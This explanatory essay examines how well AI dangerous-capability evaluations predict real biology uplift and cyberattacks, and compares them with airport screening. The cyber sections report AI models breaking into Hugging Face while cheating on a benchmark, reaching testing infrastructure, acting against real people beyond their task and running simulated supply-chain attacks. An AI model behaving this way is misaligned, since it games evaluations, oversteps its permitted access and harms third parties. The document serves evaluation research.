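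Righetti explains that as long as models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use the gap to help rule out biological risk. A high score is harder to interpret. A model that beats virologists at troubleshooting might let a beginner work almost like a virologist, or the beginner might not know what to ask it and fail to notice a wrong answer. Many of the questions have also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

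### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no biology instruction. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

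The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks as its main measure. Some of the figures below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

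| Participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extra task) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. Its clearest advantage was in cell culture, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The team tested only for a benefit from AI, which makes a low P value easier to reach. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025), but leaving out the others weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked.

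Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The main result depends on only nine people who finished, four in the AI group and five in the other. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

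Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have nearly doubled the share of beginners who finished, to about 12.4%. The trial would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

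Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than a result on the registered measure, but it does count against a very large effect in mid-2025.

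The setting also made the work easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, the cloning task was simpler than usual, and participants did not have to join the separate steps into one continuous process. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, while Active Site blocked email and chat and let participants read online forums but not post on them.

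### The same models on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores available, beginners with AI did better than experts without it.

The tasks probably explain the larger effect. Newer AI cannot, because the models were largely those used in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In a written test, a beginner can copy out whatever the model suggests, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. To that extent, the study was another test of how well the models do on exams. It also had few real beginners. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written and multiple-choice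 questions, and another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer computing tasks. The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was low even with AI, at about 17%, compared with 5% without it. That ratio of 3.4 is somewhat below the study's own estimate.

AISI found an effect of similar size on another written task. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

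Another AISI finding seems to conflict with the Active Site trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. AISI has said it hopes to publish more of this work. Success alone does not demonstrate uplift, because five participants in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks without AI.

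### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

One popular explanation for the weak laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice. A beginner who has read a chatbot's description of a technique still has to practice it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for another cause in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, they re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks from the cloning task. Part of that task is planning, in which people choose their materials and method at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

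The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may overstate the beginners' ability, because those who planned well were perhaps more able to begin with. Even so, the models often gave wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill, only months after one of them had outscored most virologists. An improved written test could have revealed some of these errors. The virology benchmark covers different problems, and specialists wrote its questions, whereas beginners often wrote poor prompts.

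Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and perform better with poor prompts, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Some SecureBio staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, so SecureBio has a stake in the question, but it bases its argument on records of what participants did.

The belief that misuse requires tacit knowledge can itself become a source of reassurance. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this warning some support. Its planners had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet.

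### What experts had predicted

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the results. The table gives the median predictions for completing all three core tasks, along with the figures Active Site had used to plan the trial.

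| Source | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning figures | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but largely because they thought 30% of beginners would succeed without AI. Their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate from the trial. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard their own work is for a beginner more than how much AI would help, although 17 people are too few to be sure.

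Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. People who want only comfort from a test have no reason to raise their estimates as well as lower them. But these respondents had no product to sell or release to approve.

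### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial ended on August 22, 2025. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed. It also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. That work is evidence that the models' advice has improved, but only a trial with a comparison group could measure how many more beginners would succeed by following it.

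Developers have meanwhile added more computer-based tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three that OpenAI described in November. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses unpublished experiments will support. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, and in the third it carries out simulated laboratory work. The same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built on images picked for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. These may well be better tests than the old quizzes, but a high score on them doesn't show how much the model would help a person working in a laboratory.

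The forecasters expected little change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters did not have the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues.

Another objection is that Active Site tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell when it is wrong, so they should benefit first. By the time a trial detects uplift in beginners, trained people may have had useful help for years. Past attackers often had training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its biological weapons had graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefense scientist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help experts in neighboring fields most by filling gaps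 in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. That makes 300 among 300 million people and 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs, so an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Such a gap is impossible on a task that 5% of beginners complete, but it is possible for a whole attack, where a beginner's chance may be tiny. A trial of separate, simplified steps therefore provides little evidence about which group matters more, and expert uplift needs separate trials.

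Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, agrees that such trials are essential but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

### An error toward alarm

The benchmark scores of early 2025 were too alarming as forecasts of what beginners could do in a laboratory. The simple form of the reassurance hypothesis predicts that they would be too reassuring.

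The benchmarks could have overstated the risk without any bias, because answering questions is only one step toward helping someone in a laboratory, and a high score shows only that one obstacle is gone. The trial also lends some support to the passes that earlier models received. If models that outscored virologists gave beginners only modest help, weaker models presumably gave them no more. This reasoning does not extend to experts.

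The trial also does not show how often the benchmarks would miss a dangerous model. Evaluators could estimate this only by testing the benchmarks on models that clearly give people large uplift in the laboratory, and the trial did not identify one. If beginners now do much better with 2026 models, the benchmarks may have been right about uplift but too early.

### Why such trials are rare

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but he points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials closer together. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, so adding another model costs little. Cost alone therefore does not explain why evaluators have built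 many benchmarks and run few trials.

Righetti blames staffing and release schedules. Four people worked on the trial full time for over a year, and he thinks the scarcest resource is people who are excellent at running one. Companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti has reason to stress the need for staff, since he uses the same essay to encourage people to apply for jobs at Active Site, but as one of the trial's senior authors he also knows the obstacles firsthand.

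He proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each model. If a trial went badly, a company could then tighten a released model's safeguards. This would not work for models with public weights, which nobody can recall. Release schedules are also a weaker excuse for skipping trials than they first appear, because a trial that validates a benchmark does not have to finish before any particular launch.

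Some of the money for the 2025 trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Developers were therefore willing, at least indirectly, to pay for a more accurate test that might have confirmed the alarm. They may have wanted a new source of reassuring results, since the cheap tests had stopped providing them. They may also have simply wanted to know the truth, and waited because there was little point in testing beginners in a laboratory while models were still failing the written questions. Whether developers fund a second trial would reveal more about their motives, now that METR has published the costs and Rodriguez and colleagues have given a specific reason to expect a worse result.

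## Hacking ability: test results compared with real attacks

Criminals and spies attack computer networks every day, so researchers can compare forecasts about AI hacking with real events, which they can't do for forecasts about engineered pandemics. The comparison is still rough, because victims often don't know whether an intruder used AI, and a developer sees only the attackers who use its own models.

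### Puzzles and simulated networks

Most of the prominent results come from two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag." In a cyber range, it has to work its way through a simulated company network, which can take dozens of linked steps across many machines. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, also lists knowledge quizzes, uplift studies and forecasts of attackers' costs.

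Puzzles are quick to run and easy to score, but finding a planted flaw may be much easier than real work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. On a genuine flaw in a large, widely used codebase, all nine frontier models scored zero. Booz Allen also says Anthropic's models spotted that flaw, so the zeros may reflect the scoring rules more than what the models noticed.

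Tests that use old flaws can also mislead. According to noze's review, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39% on the version with newer flaws. Part of the gap may exist because the newer flaws are harder.

### The case against puzzle scores

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (January 2025), Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that even an accurate puzzle score is a poor measure of risk. They start from the three usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how much harm it will do. A puzzle score covers the first part and some of the second. Attackers will adopt a new tool only if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill, or helps them get past defenses. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether the attack is new to defenders,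 and how many people could not otherwise have carried out an attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and developers had caught attackers using them for this. But the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Difficulty writing the emails had probably not been holding attackers back. The two also cite an argument that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In that case, researchers who tested how convincingly a model writes were testing the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the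 technology.

Capture-the-flag scores can also make a model look safer than it is. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security practitioner's newsletter post, Sanabria (2026) points out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges because criminals want easy money. A model that fails the hard challenges may still be very useful to them.

### Test results from March 2025 to December 2026

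To tie their tests to real attacks, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tried analyzing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and built 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 12 of them: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. In March 2025, the team concluded that the model lacked the skills for real operations and could not significantly help with a high-impact attack. They expected the AI of the time to help attackers work faster and at a larger scale, but not to give them new abilities.

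That conclusion may have been right about Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it soon stopped holding for AI in general. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version doubled the success rate.

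The test range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models beat it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run.

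AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, but no login details. The test therefore doesn't show whether Astra could stay hidden on a live network. Even so, AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and says it supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical.

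Evidence from outside simulations also suggests that the skill is real. The testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, uses real systems in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI had several models search a staging copy of its research platform for two weeks. The models found real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

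### Real attacks over the same period

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the strategy and controlled the final data theft, and the AI did much of the work in between without waiting for instructions.

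None of the 2025 models that AISI ran on The Last Ones finished it. It would have been a mistake to take those failures as evidence that the models were safe, because attackers don't need a model that can complete an attack alone. They can choose weak targets and step in when the model gets stuck.

Guru and colleagues also classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. The accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose those with enough detail to classify. Claude also graded the users' technical skill.

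The study is more useful for showing how attackers use AI. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, which is a large part of what a range tests. Most (84%) used it to evade defenses. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues had warned a year earlier that evaluations neglected evasion, and a range with no security team still can't test it fully.

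For most of 2026 there was no sign of a general surge in attacks. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

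These statements may not conflict. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays flat, and victims' reports take time to arrive. But without a published count, it is hard to know how big the rise was.

In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers used hacking software originally designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency saw. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without it, but it was noisy and easy to detect.

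### How well the scores predicted the attacks

| Date | Test result | Real event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 12 of 50 challenges | |
| November 2025 | | Anthropic reports espionage carried out largely by AI |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview is the first model to finish The Last Ones | |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic reports a shift toward riskier misuse |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test |
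| September 2026 | | AI-assisted attacks begin a "marked rise," according to the NCSC |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that both Astra models beat Zero Energy | |

Test scores and misuse both rose, but this is weak evidence that the tests predict attacks, since almost every measure of AI ability and use rose over the same period. The scores also poorly predicted the kind of attacks that followed. The models that alarmed evaluators could find unknown flaws and break into hardened networks, but the attacks that increased in the fall exploited old weaknesses, often with cheaper models.

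The Google team's prediction that attackers would gain speed and scale came closer. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses similar words, judging that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. The Google team used both test scores and records of how attackers had already tried to use AI, which is roughly what Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for.

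A high score for a restricted model might still predict what attackers will be able to do later, once open models catch up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. The increase in attacks began in September, but the attackers needed far less ability than Mythos Preview had, so the timing may be a coincidence. Epoch AI also warns that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol improved so sharply on earlier models that the old lag may no longer apply.

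These tests are also hard to judge by later attacks. If a test correctly identifies a dangerous model and the developer then restricts access to it, few attacks follow and the warning looks mistaken. The lack of a surge in attacks in the summer of 2026 is therefore not good evidence that the spring's test results were too alarming. Defenders were also using the strongest models. Epoch AI thought these models' effect up to July had been mainly positive, because people were finding and fixing many more serious flaws.

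### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models carried out the attack on their own while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Epoch AI argued the next day that the models' ability to do this was no surprise. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that frontier models, with their safeguards disabled, could find unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight and concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. But the scores it cites existed before the intrusion, so in this case the capability tests were a correct warning.

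The failure was in predicting the models' propensity to attack, which those benchmarks did not measure. At least one earlier case had hinted at this propensity. According to Epoch AI, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the testing infrastructure itself. Sol's frequent attacks in OpenAI's honeypot tests suggest that evaluators could have measured this propensity. OpenAI published those results in September, after the intrusion.

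The intrusion also makes Sol's later failure on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, less reassuring. Sol had already taken part in a successful attack on a real company, although with help from a stronger model.

Other evaluators had similar trouble. According to Martin's September report, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September, after tightening its controls.

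Tests of propensity do not yet give consistent results. Astra never attacked in OpenAI's honeypots, but Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the same model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects in AISI's tests. The scenarios differed, so both results may be accurate. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would probably have concluded that Astra had passed.

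### What followed the alarming results

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as a coalition's emergency response that began before the model's release.

The results also changed US policy. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety evaluations on his first day in office. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models and that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government testing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that federal agencies had until August 1 to establish a classified process for measuring what the models could do.

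This is some of the best evidence against the reassurance hypothesis. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model after an unwelcome result, and an administration that had dismissed safety worries asked for more testing. Officials who wanted only reassurance could have accepted Anthropic's decision without asking for more.

However, this evidence comes from the area where, under the hypothesis, people should care most about accuracy. Hackers target governments and large companies, which therefore suffer if a test misses a dangerous model. Their reaction is weaker evidence about harms that fall on other people. A voluntary program may also end up providing reassurance itself, especially since the government has not published its testing framework. Whether it does depends largely on how officials respond when a model does alarmingly well.

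Evaluators also replaced tests that had become too easy for models. Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI worked on harder ones, and Anthropic began developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that measures both whether a jailbreak is possible and what it leads to. That would fill part of the gap that Lukošiūtė and Swanda identified. But David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI red teaming, told Axios that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

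New tests alone do not show that anyone wants accuracy. Once every strong model can solve a puzzle, it can no longer make a model look safe, so even people who wanted only reassurance would need a new one. Models are also more likely to fail a harder test, and people may take a failure to hack as a sign of safety. AISI's work is better evidence of a demand for accuracy, because AISI has no model to sell. It spent five months on a range that it expected to last much longer than it did, then published both the alarming result and its own setup error.

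### Alarm as advertising

A skeptic might reply that an alarming result helps sell a cybersecurity model. A model that can break into a hardened network can also find the holes in a customer's network, and companies pay for that. Alex Goryachev makes a similar point about Astra, noting that its Critical rating comes from a sentence OpenAI chose to publish about its own product. The security vendor MindFort cites the perfect ExploitBench score to support its view that Astra is the strongest cyber model anyone has shipped.

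Other firms benefit from alarm. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to the government, uses its own test results in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) to argue that the United States must quickly build up AI for cyber offense and defense.

If alarming results attract buyers, it is harder to tell from a test's errors whether evaluators are producing results that reassure their buyers. A test that overstates danger would normally count against that idea, but a developer could publish it because it impresses different buyers, who might care no more about its accuracy than buyers who want the model to pass.

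The argument has limits because AISI's tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face both indicate that the ability was real, and an accurate evaluation can be good advertising. Marketing also does not explain why OpenAI reported that its own models had attacked another company, although OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack secret for long.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its announcements. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after news of the slowdown, so it may well have gained more from the publicity than it lost from the delay. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview is harder to explain this way. Scarcity may have made the model more attractive to the customers who could get it, but within weeks Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its abilities. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have announced the scores and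 sold the model to everyone with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

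## Airport screening and the idea of security theater

Airport screening, like AI safety evaluation, tests for a rare and severe harm, but it is much older. US screeners check well over a million passengers a day, almost none of whom are dangerous. Undercover inspectors have measured how often screeners miss weapons, which nobody has been able to do for the dangers that dangerous-capability evaluations look for. The inspectors found that screeners missed most weapons, but the government kept relying on the screening.

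The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. According to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), he coined it specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001 to take over airport screening.

### Feeling safe and being safe

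Schneier (2008) points out in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that "security" refers both to people's real chance of coming to harm and to how safe they feel. People mostly decide based on the feeling. A government or company can therefore satisfy them by making them safer and hoping they notice, or it can make them feel safer without reducing the risk and hope they don't realize this.

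Schneier (2007) argues in *The Psychology of Security* that the feeling of security usually matches reality because human instincts about danger evolved to deal with everyday threats. The two differ when a danger is unlike everyday experience. According to Schneier, people tend to exaggerate several kinds of risk, including those that are rare, spectacular, deliberate or outside their control, and play down risks that are common and familiar. Someone who knows that cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year may still be more afraid of flying.

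People correct these errors when they have seen enough successes and failures to draw a conclusion, and when strong emotion isn't clouding their judgment. If a company sells a useless burglar alarm, people will soon see from crime rates that it doesn't work. But if a government sets up a new antiterrorism system and there are no attacks before or after, nobody can tell whether it worked. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was like the burglar alarm, since users noticed the flattery within days. A test for help with engineered pandemics is like the antiterrorism system, since the absence of such a pandemic wouldn't show whether the test worked.

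### Why officials prefer measures that people can see

An official can have a reason to keep a checkpoint rule that does nothing to prevent attacks. The rule delays each passenger by a minute or two, but if the official drops it and an attack follows, voters may blame the official even if the rule could not have stopped the attack. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, a psychology study whose abstract appears in Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011), similarly argues that the blame officials expect for failing to prevent an attack may influence what they spend money on.

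Fear of blame also leads governments to favor measures that voters can see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that can spend on visible defenses, such as checkpoints, against one kind of attack, or on general work that voters can't observe, such as intelligence. The terrorists can switch to another kind of attack. In this model, the mix of spending that benefits the government most politically differs from the mix that would make people safest.

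In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, Schneier writes that scared people need something done that will make them feel safe, and that politicians naturally want to do something in a crisis. His example is the photo ID check at the door of an office building. It looks like security, but nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor owns an ID card protects anyone.

All of this can happen without officials being cynical, and visible measures can also be useful. Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they need to fight back. But as Rahmanan points out, searching passengers might stop someone from setting off a bomb in the cabin, which a locked cockpit cannot do.

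### The covert tests

In 2015, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, sent undercover auditors through airport checkpoints with mock explosives and banned weapons. The results were classified, but officials briefed on them told ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*).

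That is a sensitivity of about 4%. With only 70 tests, the true figure could plausibly have been from 1% to 12%, but even 12% is very low. If screeners also stopped 4% of harmless passengers, getting through the checkpoint would have been no evidence that someone was unarmed.

The inspector general, John Roth, could not confirm the number in public, but he described the tests to a Senate committee. His written testimony, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), explains that his auditors, who had no special training, tested eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results. Some of these airports used private screeners, so the problem was not limited to government staff. The equipment, the procedures and the people had all failed, and Roth's team found "layers of security simply missing."

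He added that the results were no surprise. His office had found serious weaknesses in body scanners in 2011, in access to secure areas in 2012 and in baggage screening in 2014. The government had spent more than $550 million on baggage screening since 2009 without improving it. Lack of money therefore does not explain that failure, though the difficulty of the technical problem might.

Roth reports that within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results, the department's secretary called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to fix the problems. After the leak, the secretary moved the agency's acting head to another post. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that the TSA retrained its screeners, which led to longer lines in early 2016. Making passengers wait longer suggests that the government wanted more than reassurance.

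The next known results were still poor. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source, when asked whether screening had failed 80% of a new round of tests, replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS reported a failure rate above 70%, according to Fox News. If these leaks are accurate, screeners went from catching about one item in 25 to catching one in four or five. That would be a real improvement, although the two rounds may have differed in difficulty.

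The TSA also ran its own covert tests, which had been producing better results. Zenko describes a government audit that compared tests at 40 airports and found that screeners did worse when outside contractors ran them than when local TSA staff did. Local offices had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize, and some resorted to new hires or staff from other agencies. This is a human version of evaluation awareness, and it likewise inflated scores. Headquarters neither required local managers to act on recommendations from the tests nor tracked whether they did.

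Airport screening continued after the public learned that it usually failed, as the reassurance hypothesis predicts. But the law required passengers to go through it, and they had no better checkpoint to choose. Officials could also reasonably have decided to repair a bad test because they had nothing to replace it with.

### The end of the shoe rule

In December 2001, a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight, and screeners began asking people to take off their shoes. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) dates the federal requirement to 2006. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it on July 8, 2025, saying the TSA now had the technology and the extra layers of screening to do without it.

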